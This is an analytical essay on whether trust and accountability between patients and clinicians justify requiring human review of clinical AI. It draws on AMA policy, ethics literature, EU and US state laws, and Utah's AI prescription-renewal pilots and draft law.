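# Trust and the patient-clinician relationship as a reason to limit AI in clinical care

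## The argument and the decisions it concerns

Clinical AI is software that contributes to the diagnosis, treatment, monitoring or triage of an individual patient. Most of it advises clinicians, but some can now act without them, and doctors, lawmakers and ethicists disagree about whether it should. One influential argument for limiting it is based on the relationship between patients and clinicians. Patients are ill, often frightened, and rarely able to check what a clinician tells them, so they have to trust the clinician, and the clinician has to answer to them for the results. Many medical associations, lawmakers and ethicists conclude that a human clinician must oversee consequential decisions that involve AI, meaning those that can materially change a patient's health or access to care, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a discharge. Some doctors think such a rule may leave patients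 with worse care than the software would give them on its own.

### One prescription, three arrangements

A hypothetical 67-year-old woman sees her doctor because her heart flutters. A recording shows atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets blood pool in the upper chambers of the heart and form clots. A clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. A blood thinner makes that much less likely but raises the risk of bleeding, occasionally in the gut or the brain. She has high blood pressure, which adds to her risk of stroke. She also takes ibuprofen most days for a bad knee. This makes bleeding more likely, but it isn't in her record because she buys it at the supermarket. Her father lost his speech to a stroke, and she fears that more than a bleed. An AI system processes her record and recommends a blood thinner.

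In the advice version of the case, the doctor reads the software's recommendation on a screen, talks to the patient and decides. When the recommendation appears can vary. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) distinguishes a sequential workflow, in which the clinician forms a view before seeing the software's output, from a concurrent one, in which the output is available from the start.

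In the prepared-order version, the system fills in the drug, the dose and the follow-up blood test, but the order goes ahead only when the doctor releases it. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for routine work, in which an "AI Resident" assembles low-risk packages under a fixed protocol for clinicians to review.

In the autonomous version, the system sends the prescription to the pharmacy itself. The woman gets a message explaining what the tablets are for, and she starts taking them before any clinician has looked at her case.

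All three versions may use the same drug and dose, but they differ in who decides. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) offers a five-level scale for classifying such arrangements.

| Level | Name | In the blood-thinner case |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The system displays her stroke risk and the relevant guideline |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The system recommends a blood thinner; the doctor decides and writes the order |
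| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The system prepares the order; the doctor releases it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The system prescribes within set limits, and no doctor approves this prescription |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The system runs her treatment over months and changes dose or drug as results come in |

Liu and Liu name two of the borders. At the "action-enablement boundary", between A1 and A2, the software starts preparing actions that a computer can carry out, and a person must give explicit, informed authorization in each case before they are carried out. At the "delegation boundary", between A2 and A3, an action can go ahead without anyone authorizing that case at the time. Clinician review, in which a licensed clinician judges the AI output for a particular patient before it takes effect, therefore belongs to A1 and A2, and autonomous clinical AI begins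 at A3.

A2 is harder to satisfy than it looks because the authorization must be informed. A doctor who signs sixty prepared orders without opening them has not given informed authorization under Liu and Liu's definition. Apart from the signature, that practice is hard to distinguish from A3.

A single product can also have several autonomy levels, because Liu and Liu classify a task and an action within a particular workflow. The same software might be at A1 when it chooses the woman's drug and at A3 when it books her next kidney test. Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional, and they say that a system's level does not show that any action delegated to it is safe.

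Clinics can also divide the work by patient. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* proposes this kind of division, with the AI acting alone on some cases and supporting clinicians on others. A clinic might let the system prescribe blood thinners for patients with simple records and send everyone else to a doctor. The woman's record would probably look simple because the ibuprofen is missing from it.

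### Review, monitoring and audit

Human oversight is broader than clinician review and covers any arrangement in which a person can check, change or stop what an AI system does. In the American Medical Informatics Association's diagram *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, the person may be "in the loop", approving each action beforehand; "on the loop", supervising a system that acts independently and stepping in if needed; or "out of the loop", with no human review. Audit, the inspection of past decisions, can accompany any of these.

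The three kinds of oversight would affect the woman with the irregular heartbeat differently. Under review, a doctor checks her prescription before it reaches the pharmacy and may think to ask about painkillers. Under monitoring, a clinician watches several hundred prescriptions go out each day, with alarms for odd doses or falling blood counts, and can stop any or all of them. Under audit, a committee samples last quarter's prescriptions and compares them with what happened to the patients. It might discover that the system regularly misses over-the-counter painkillers, a pattern that a doctor reviewing one case at a time would be unlikely to spot. That discovery would protect later patients, but the woman would already have taken both drugs for three months.

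People who call for "oversight" do not always say which of these they want. Zhai combines clinician review of the prepared work with "human-on-the-loop supervision", two things that AMIA's vocabulary separates. According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, current governance frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should scale with autonomy or what level of review remains meaningful. A proposed Utah law tries to define meaningful review exactly, as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

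### What doctors use AI for in 2026

Most AI in medical practice is still some way from the delegation boundary. The best recent US figures come from the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) by the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest organization of doctors. The AMA surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026, and 72 percent of those who answered the question said they had built at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48 percent in 2024 and 38 percent in 2023. The AMA's headline figure of 81 percent, for "awareness or use", also includes the 9 percent who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

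The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39 percent. Thirty percent used AI to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28 percent used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes. Only 17 percent used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12 percent in 2024. Among physicians who thought diagnostic assistance relevant to their work, 45 percent were already using it or expected to by the end of the year. These figures are self-reported by volunteers and probably omit some AI that runs inside other software without the doctor noticing.

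Much of doctors' use of AI is therefore for paperwork, and much of that is not clinical AI as defined above. When AI is used in treatment, a person usually reviews the output before it affects the patient. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* describes current deployments as still substantially under human supervision. The best-known exception is in Utah, where the state has let an AI system renew prescriptions. For now, the argument from trust mainly concerns how far to extend AI's role in care.

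### Who makes the argument

The American Medical Association (AMA) has made this argument repeatedly in 2026. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reported on June 10 that the association's House of Delegates had adopted policies at its annual meeting under which AI should be an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker". The AMA called transparency, accountability and physician oversight essential wherever AI is used in patient care. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that patients deserve decisions "guided by a physician who understands their individual needs". Under the policies, the AMA also opposes letting health insurers substitute even "semiautonomous" systems for a physician's review of coverage decisions.

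Some of the pressure came from the Texas Medical Association (TMA). According to Pierce, in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, the TMA had approved its own policy against AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool, or as a substitute for a physician in managing care. It then asked the Texas delegation to take the idea to the AMA. The AMA agreed to seek laws requiring such tools to work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician", with auditable data on their safety and efficacy. Philip Bernard, who chairs the TMA's committee on health technology, explained the position by saying that the long-term result of letting autonomous agents replace a physician's decisions "is the breakdown of the patient-physician relationship".

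Bernard offers no data for this forecast. Physicians in the AMA's survey named the patient-physician relationship and privacy among their greatest concerns about AI, yet more of them expected AI to help the relationship than to harm it. This does not refute Bernard, because the respondents were thinking about tools of the kind they use, mostly for documents and summaries, while Bernard was talking about systems that decide alone.

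In August the AMA explained its reasoning at more length in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). The first responsibility it lists opens with the line "Trust remains the foundation of medical practice." According to the AMA, physicians provide the trusted relationship in which patients make sense of information and cope with uncertainty. The AMA raises accountability separately, in a passage on clinical judgment, writing that patients will keep relying on physicians for "the synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot" provide.

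The AMA's August text is milder than the slogans around it. It says that the association does not aim to preserve every task physicians perform today, and that physicians should help define "where human oversight remains essential", which implies that oversight may not be essential everywhere. Whyte was blunter in an interview with Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*: "physicians have to be in the loop". A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March was also blunter, calling for model legislation against AI as a "prescriptive or care management substitute for a physician" and against independent licenses for AI "providers". The association took up licensing again in November, in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, and has also proposed a framework on liability for clinical AI.

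The AMA represents people whose work and income are at stake, so it helps that ethicists have reached a similar conclusion by a separate argument. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) builds on the work of the philosophers of medicine Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma. On this view, illness leaves a person dependent and vulnerable, and a clinician responds with an "act of profession", a public commitment to use medical knowledge for the patient's good. The clinician then has to decide what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI can help diagnose atrial fibrillation and list possible drugs. But deciding what should be done for a woman who fears a stroke more than a bleed takes practical wisdom, which Omeljančiuk and colleagues think AI lacks.

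Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility, and that AI systems do none of these. They write that a patient in the care of an algorithm would have "no one to entrust with his or her vulnerability". They conclude that clinicians must keep "meaningful human control", which includes the authority to override the software and a ban on forced automation. A skeptic could answer that a well-designed system would ask a patient what she fears and weigh her reply. Omeljančiuk and colleagues would presumably call that an imitation of judgment, and much of the philosophical dispute is about whether the difference between imitated and real judgment matters to the patient.

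### The six premises

Neither the doctors' associations nor the ethicists lay out their reasoning as a list. Separated into steps, it comes to this:

1. Good care depends on patients' well-placed trust in whoever decides about their treatment.
2. An AI system cannot be trusted in the required sense.
3. Someone must answer to the patient for each consequential decision, and an AI system cannot.
4. Patients lose trust when AI decides without a clinician.
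5. Clinician review preserves trust and accountability without making care worse.
6. These goods justify a legal requirement.

If all six are true, the law should require clinician review, and the autonomous version of the blood-thinner case should be illegal.

The premises are of different kinds, and evidence for one often has no bearing on another. Premise 2 depends on what trust is. Most philosophers distinguish trust from reliance, which is acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform in a certain way. On most accounts, trust adds a belief in the other's goodwill, commitment or obligation. Surveys cannot settle whether an AI system is capable of these. Premise 4 is a prediction about how patients will behave, so surveys and experiments can provide direct evidence about it. Premise 6 is a claim about how law should be used. A person could accept the first five premises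 and still prefer to leave the matter to hospitals, professional norms or the patient's own choice.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 form a trust strand. The word "well-placed" matters in premise 1 because patients can be wrong to trust something, or wrong to distrust it. If premise 2 is true and premise 4 is false, the woman happily trusts a system that is incapable of the goodwill she attributes to it, and the case for a clinician is that she needs protection from this mistake. If premise 4 is true and premise 2 is false, her distrust is the mistake, and better information might be a more sensible remedy than a rule about who signs prescriptions.

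Premise 3 is a separate strand of the argument, about accountability. Accountability means having to explain a decision to those it affects and to bear consequences if it was wrong; legal liability to pay compensation is one part of it. If the woman bleeds, she can ask her doctor why the doctor chose that drug, and she can complain to a licensing board or sue. In the autonomous version, it is not obvious whom she would ask. Physicians are concerned about accountability too. When the AMA asked them to rank seven regulatory measures by how much each would raise their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it, clear liability frameworks ranked highest, with 31 percent placing them first.

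Each strand of the argument could hold even if the other failed. If patients came to trust AI systems completely, and philosophers agreed they were right to, someone would still have to answer for the woman's bleed, so premise 3 would stand. A company might satisfy the demand for accountability without any clinician reviewing the prescription if it accepted full responsibility for its system, named a person to explain every decision, and paid promptly for every injury. But a patient who wanted her own doctor to decide would still not get what she wanted. Both strands depend on premises 5 and 6 to get from a human good to a legal duty of clinician review.

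The trust and accountability strands also differ from the simpler argument that doctors should be there to catch AI's mistakes. That safety argument depends on error rates. If the system chose the right blood thinner more often than cardiologists did, the argument would weaken and could even become a case for keeping doctors out. Error rates are not part of the trust and accountability strands. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that a clinician who declines without justification to use a tool that demonstrably reduces errors fails in a professional duty, but they still require human control.

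In practice, people mix the arguments. The AMA's June statement mentions bias and patient outcomes alongside accountability. Some appeals to accountability are really about safety. If doctors should be held responsible because it makes them careful, then accountability is a way to reduce errors, and a better way could replace it.

Premise 5 still makes the argument depend on safety, because it requires that review not make care worse. An opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA*, whose authors include the former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, disputes that this condition is met. As Owens reports, they argue that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" doctors at five cognitive tasks, including diagnosis and the choice of treatment, and that keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse outcomes. They expect superior autonomous systems to be ready for some medical workflows,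 maybe many, by 2030. Whyte replied that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which is "an art", but this does not address the claim about outcomes. If Emanuel and his coauthors are right, a patient like the woman with atrial fibrillation would face a somewhat higher chance of a stroke or a bleed because her doctor was involved, and defenders of mandatory review would have to say how much of that risk is worth accepting for the sake of trust and accountability.

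## Rules that require a human decision-maker, and Utah's exception

Lawmakers have begun to settle parts of this dispute by statute. US state legislators introduced 15 bills on AI and health in 2023 and 168 in 2025, according to *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)* (Lattof, 2026), a memo for Colorado's legislature. Two general European Union laws also apply to medical decisions. None of the five rules below requires a clinician to review every diagnosis and prescription. The reasons for the rules are mostly safety and preventing wrongful refusals of care, with some concern for accountability and very little for patients' trust in clinicians.

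| Rule | Decisions covered | Who must act, and how | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Those involving "high-risk" systems, including many AI medical devices and emergency triage | Trained people must be able to override and stop the system | Safety and fundamental rights |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with significant effects on a person | Someone with authority must step in if the person asks | Fairness and accountability |
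| California SB 1120 | An insurer's refusal, delay or change of care as not medically necessary | A physician or other competent professional must decide from the patient's own case | Wrongful refusals |
| Texas SB 815 | An insurer's finding that care is unnecessary or inappropriate | People must make the finding, without an automated decision system | Wrongful refusals |
| Illinois law on AI in therapy (2025) | Psychotherapy | A licensed professional must conduct it and approve any AI-drafted treatment plan | Safety, with some accountability |

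### Europe's general laws

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

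Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to be a clinician, or anyone to see an output before it takes effect. The oversight has to match the system's risk and autonomy, so a regulator could demand more oversight for a blood thinner than for an appointment reminder. But a clinic where one trained person watches several hundred prescriptions go out each day might well comply. One of the Act's purposes is to promote "trustworthy" AI, but this means trust in the technology, whereas the doctors' associations are worried about patients' trust in people.

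The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 to stand-alone uses such as emergency triage, and in August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU has since been moving to push these dates back to December 2027 and August 2028. Even under the original dates, makers of AI medical devices would not have to comply with Article 14 yet.

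Since 2018, GDPR Article 22 has given people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, but a fully automated decision that uses health data generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. A patient who consents can still give her own view, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

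Under Article 22, a European clinic could probably send the prescription for the woman with atrial fibrillation automatically if she had explicitly agreed. She could then insist that a person review it. The article therefore gives patients something close to accountability, but they can waive the human decision, and the person who intervenes need not be a doctor.

A decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs off on it. European data protection authorities say the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A hospital whose doctors sign whatever the software recommends could face the same argument.

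### Insurers and therapists in the United States

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, insurers may use AI to process requests for care. But only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history. The bill's author, state senator Josh Becker, argued that an algorithm cannot fully know a patient's history and needs.

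Texas's SB 815, which took effect in September 2025, is stricter about software. It bars an insurer's reviewers from using an automated decision system to make an adverse finding, even in part, and its definition includes systems that only suggest a decision. Insurers can still use AI for administrative work and fraud detection. A New York law that doesn't mention AI has a similar effect, because it allows only a clinical peer reviewer to issue an adverse finding.

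The California and Texas laws restrict the use of software to deny care but largely allow its use to approve care. If their sponsors had thought that only a person should make consequential decisions, they would presumably have covered approvals too, since approving an unnecessary operation can also harm a patient. The laws are better understood as protection against insurers that save money by refusing care. They offer little support for limiting AI on grounds of trust, because the reviewer at an insurance company has no relationship with the patient.

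Illinois came closer to requiring that care itself come from a person. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and some other support. They may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions. They must also review any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine companies and therapists up to $10,000 per violation.

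The ban on therapeutic conversation goes further than requiring clinician review, because a therapist who read and approved every message from a chatbot would still be breaking the law. Even so, the Act's stated purpose is safety, specifically protecting people from unqualified providers. The Act also addresses accountability by making the professional fully responsible for the AI's outputs.

Other state rules concern records and disclosure. Texas lets practitioners use AI if they review all the records it creates, and patients must be told when an AI system is used in their treatment, according to an American Medical Association brief on state legislation. In California, a clinic that sends a patient AI-written clinical information must say that no medical professional reviewed it, as the law firm Hooper Lundy explains. Patients must then decide for themselves how much to value the unreviewed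 message.

### What international bodies say about the relationship

Trust between doctor and patient is more prominent in statements that have no legal force. The World Medical Association, which represents national associations of doctors, adopted the Declaration of Cordoba in 2020. The declaration describes the doctor-patient relationship as a privileged bond based on trust and as a moral activity arising from the doctor's duty to relieve suffering. In its statement on AI, first adopted in 2019, the association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" because it wants the technology to support doctors' decisions rather than replace them.

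The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health relies more on autonomy and accountability. Its first principle is that people should remain in control of health care systems and medical decisions, and another calls for ways to question decisions and obtain redress. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, commissioned a report on AI and the doctor-patient relationship from the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt in 2021. Mittelstadt warned that clinicians could lose skills, that liability could shift away from those who should bear it, and that a patient's own account of her health could count for less beside the data. This last change would harm the woman who fears a stroke more than a bleed, even if a doctor signed every order.

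### What Utah waived

Utah has gone furthest in the other direction. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can agree to suspend particular rules for one company at a time while the state gathers evidence. The office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing reached such an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant and sells $39 video visits with doctors. They signed it in October 2025, although its published title is still *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and the service opened to patients in January 2026.

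The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* gave the state's reasons as innovation, better patient care, more capacity for providers and lower costs. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of their territory. Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need.

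The agreement lets Doctronic's system authorize renewals, and the licensing division promises not to treat that as unlawful conduct. The division also promises not to act against a provider who serves only as the "named prescriber" on the AI's renewals, as long as that provider has no direct contact with patients. Doctronic's system is exempt from the requirement in Utah's telehealth law to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Patients keep their right to sue.

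Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration had signaled it would not intervene.

### How a renewal works

Doctronic's system can't start a drug or change a dose, so the woman with atrial fibrillation would still need a doctor to put her on a blood thinner. After that, she might never need to ask her doctor for a routine renewal between required visits. The pilot's list includes two common blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, with atrial fibrillation as an approved use. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, counted 192 drugs on the list. The office later removed two, butalbital and flecainide.

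To renew a prescription, the patient would prove her identity and photograph her pill bottle. The system would check Surescripts, a prescription database, for a more recent order. It would then ask what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or the right blood tests. It would also ask about allergies and everything else she takes, including supplements. If the answers fit its guidelines, it would send a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to her pharmacy. If they conflicted or suggested a complication, it would pass the case to a physician. She or her pharmacist could also ask for a physician at any point. The price is $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

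This is more thorough than a doctor's quick signature, and it might well reveal the ibuprofen. But if the woman didn't think to mention it, a prescription database would not show tablets she bought at the supermarket. According to Nonalgorithmic, researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found nothing in the public materials to show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. The system can ask the woman whether she has had her kidney test, but it may not be able to read the result.

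The amount of human oversight declines in three phases:

- **Phase one:** a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. This originally applied to the first 250 patients. It now applies to the first 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, and the office must approve the move to the next phase.
- **Phase two:** the system sends renewals directly, and physicians review the next 1,000 afterward.
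- **Phase three:** the system works on its own, while physicians check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month and look at the escalated cases every quarter.

On Liu and Liu's scale, phase one is level A2 and phase two crosses the delegation boundary to A3. A physician who spots a mistake in phase two might still reach the woman before it hurts her, but she would probably have the tablets already. In phase three, a doctor would probably never look at her renewal.

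### What the pilot has found

Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter. According to Nonalgorithmic, these figures come from data that Doctronic reported to the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and public radio station KUER published. Doctronic says that its system agreed with human doctors 97 percent of the time and that there were no adverse events.

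The low completion rate could mean that the system is appropriately cautious, that it isn't very useful yet, or that many people asked for drugs outside the pilot. The state tells companies to treat handing a case to a person as the system working correctly, so the low rate alone is not a failure. Still, the pilot has relieved doctors of less work than the number of requests might suggest.

The 97 percent figure is also hard to interpret because it measures agreement with doctors rather than what happened to patients. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the results for the state. They flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns, and in each case both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. That is a little over 2 percent if they checked every renewal the AI completed, and more if they checked fewer. Neither number shows whether the AI does worse than ordinary practice, because neither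 measures how often doctors renew drugs they shouldn't.

Before the pilot, Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The company's AI chose the same leading diagnosis as the clinician in 81 percent of them and a compatible treatment plan in 99.2 percent. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study. Treating urgent-care patients is also different from noticing that someone's long-term medicine no longer suits them, so I expect results from the renewals themselves to be much better evidence.

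### Is a renewal a medical decision?

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page describes routine renewals as "administrative work" that slows down clinics. The pilot's critics think this description is the central mistake. In a letter of April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that every refill requires a clinical decision, because someone has to adjust doses, watch for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the drug still works. Without such decisions, it warned, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and it recommended suspending the program immediately.

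Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made the same objection in May, telling the office that renewals often require individual judgment about changes in a patient's condition, overdue laboratory work, side effects and interactions. The group cited a *New England Journal of Medicine* analysis by Sara Gerke and colleagues, whose title describes the pilot as "Autonomous AI Managing Patient Care". Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the licensing board, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months. "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now," he said, as Nonalgorithmic reports.

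Doctronic's proposal, by contrast, describes clinicians often renewing prescriptions without contacting the patient or by asking a standard set of questions. Both accounts could be true if the board is describing good practice and the company is describing common practice. A fair test would compare the AI with current practice, including the renewals that patients don't get in time.

The state answered the board a day later in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It refused to suspend the pilot because physicians were still approving every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the system was not allowed to handle controlled substances, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory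 and that such letters should originate in public meetings.

In April, the state had a good answer to the charge that the pilot was dangerous. News From The States reported that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents by then, though outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities when people deliberately tried to misuse the system. The state's answer to the board's larger point was weaker, because the main safeguard it cited was the physician review that the pilot is designed to remove. Its case for the later phases depends on results from the first.

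The board and the state argued about safety and about who should have had a say, and neither based its case on trust between patients and doctors. The board has since set up an AI working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals.

### Who answers for a renewal

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives assurances about responsibility in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It says that every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, that the company must have malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself, and that patients keep their legal remedies. It also says that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched".

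That last assurance is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement. The standards may still exist, but the licensing division has promised not to enforce several of them against a physician who only lends a name to the AI's renewals. If the woman had a serious bleed after a bad renewal, she could find a doctor's name on the label and complain to the division, which has agreed not to discipline that doctor for this role. She could still sue, although she would learn very little from the name on the label about who had made the decision.

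A lawsuit might be difficult too. According to Nonalgorithmic, the researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that Doctronic's terms of service deny any physician-patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. They argued that a named clinician with a license and an insurer is responsible for an ordinary renewal, whereas responsibility for a Doctronic renewal is divided among the developer, a contracted physician, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms. The office says that companies in its program may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. A court or an arbitrator might have to decide whether terms like these amount to such a disclaimer.

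The office seems aware of the problem. On its *Policy Work* page, it says it wants responsibility to fall "where the real decision was made" rather than on the person who is easiest to identify. A named prescriber who has never seen the patient is a very clear example of such a person.

### From renewals to new treatment

Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and the office could decide whether to extend it. On December 1, Nonalgorithmic described the pilot as still running under a state agreement. By then Utah had also approved more ambitious uses. In October, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

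In one of the newer pilots, Nolla Health will use AI to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. The AI will start new treatments rather than renew existing ones, and the state has made the early checks stricter. At first, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. Before physicians can switch to reviewing prescriptions after they are issued, the system must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and miss none of the conditions that should stop it from prescribing. A severe adverse event returns the whole service to full physician review.

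The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla Health is less generous about legal remedies than the Doctronic agreement. The Doctronic agreement preserves the remedies of anyone "harmed" by the AI. The Nolla Health agreement refers to people who are "physically harmed", and only to remedies under laws that it does not waive.

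Legion Health, a virtual clinic, plans to start a Utah pilot before the end of 2026 in which AI renews some psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients, according to *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026). Illinois does not allow an AI system even to hold a therapeutic conversation with such a patient.

### Utah's draft law

On November 24, 2026, the office and state representative Dave Shallenberger published draft legislation for the 2027 session that would turn some of this experience into permanent rules. The office calls the text "not set in stone". According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft divides clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an "affirmative decision". A directive system acts before a provider reviews the case, but only as an approved protocol allows.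 An integrated autonomous system can diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review.

Much therefore depends on what counts as meaningful review. Besides evaluating each patient's output beforehand, the provider must have the authority to change or reject it. The draft names five practices that do not qualify:

- checking only a sample of outputs
- checking an output once the patient already has it
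- confirming merely that the software worked or that the paperwork is in order
- letting an output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- assigning review to a clinician who is overloaded, rushed or missing the facts needed to judge each case

This is much more demanding than Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It would rule out a doctor signing sixty prepared orders unread, and it accounts for some of the evidence on whether reviewers catch errors. It would also rule out much of what Utah currently counts as oversight, because the checks in Doctronic's second phase come after the patient has her prescription and those in the third phase cover only a sample.

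The draft would still allow directive and autonomous systems to operate under a temporary agreement with the state, with regular audits. No agreement could waive malpractice liability. Clinician review would become the default, and companies would have to negotiate each exception.

Hospitals would have to record the version and class of every AI tool they run and which patients they use it on. They would also have to record who may act on its output, who is told about failures and who is legally responsible. They could not require anyone to use a tool as a condition of employment or payment.

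The liability rules differ greatly for reviewed and unreviewed systems. A clinician who acts on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard of care if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could overturn this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer.

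Suppose the woman's doctor accepts the AI's recommendation of a blood thinner, nobody asks whether she takes painkillers, and she bleeds. The doctor could say that nothing on the screen suggested she was taking ibuprofen. The woman's lawyer could reply that any reasonable doctor asks about painkillers before prescribing a blood thinner, and a jury would have to choose between the two arguments.

If the system had prescribed the drug without review, the draft would treat whoever controlled it as a health care provider who could be sued for malpractice. That includes the developer and anyone else with the power, formally or in practice, to deploy the system, change its settings, direct it, limit it or switch it off. The woman could recover the full amount from any one of them. In some cases she might have an easier claim after an autonomous decision than after one a doctor had reviewed. This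 matters for premise 3 because it suggests that a legislature can make someone answerable for an AI system's decision without requiring a clinician to review it.

### Federal moves toward autonomous care

Some federal politicians want to make autonomous clinical AI easier to use. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee, released a discussion draft called the PATIENT AI Act in October 2026, with comments due on December 1. According to Nonalgorithmic, it would have Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. The Healthy Technology Act, a 2025 House bill, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state authorized it and the Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved it. At the state level, the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* is a model bill for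 licensing such systems.

A federal rule that takes effect on December 28 may also make Utah's draft harder for hospitals to follow. The rule ends a requirement that certified health record systems disclose how their predictive tools were built and how well they perform. Utah's draft would require hospitals to obtain that information before using a tool.

Medicare payment could matter more than either bill on prescribing. Patients in Utah pay Doctronic $4 themselves, and few companies can build a business on pilots that one state may end at any time. If Medicare paid for autonomous care, companies would have a reason to seek permission in every state. The woman with atrial fibrillation, who at 67 is old enough for Medicare, would be among the patients they most wanted to reach.

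## What trust in a clinician is, and what it does for patients

The doctors' associations begin their argument with patients' trust in their doctors, which gets little attention in Utah's rules. Premise 1 is that good care depends on patients' well-placed trust in whoever decides about their treatment. It is easier to defend as a claim about what sick people need from those who treat them than as a claim about what happens to their health when they don't get it, though it is partly both.

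### Why patients have to depend on doctors

The woman with atrial fibrillation can't feel a clot forming, or easily check whether her doctor has weighed the risk of bleeding correctly. *Assessment of Trust in Physician*, a review of the questionnaires researchers use to measure trust, points out that patients also have less power than their doctors and often can't avoid relying on them.

Getting help makes her even more vulnerable, since she has to reveal private facts and take a drug that can make her bleed. The philosopher Annette Baier explained in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that this is unavoidable because people can't look after everything they value alone, and anyone close enough to look after a person's health is also close enough to damage it.

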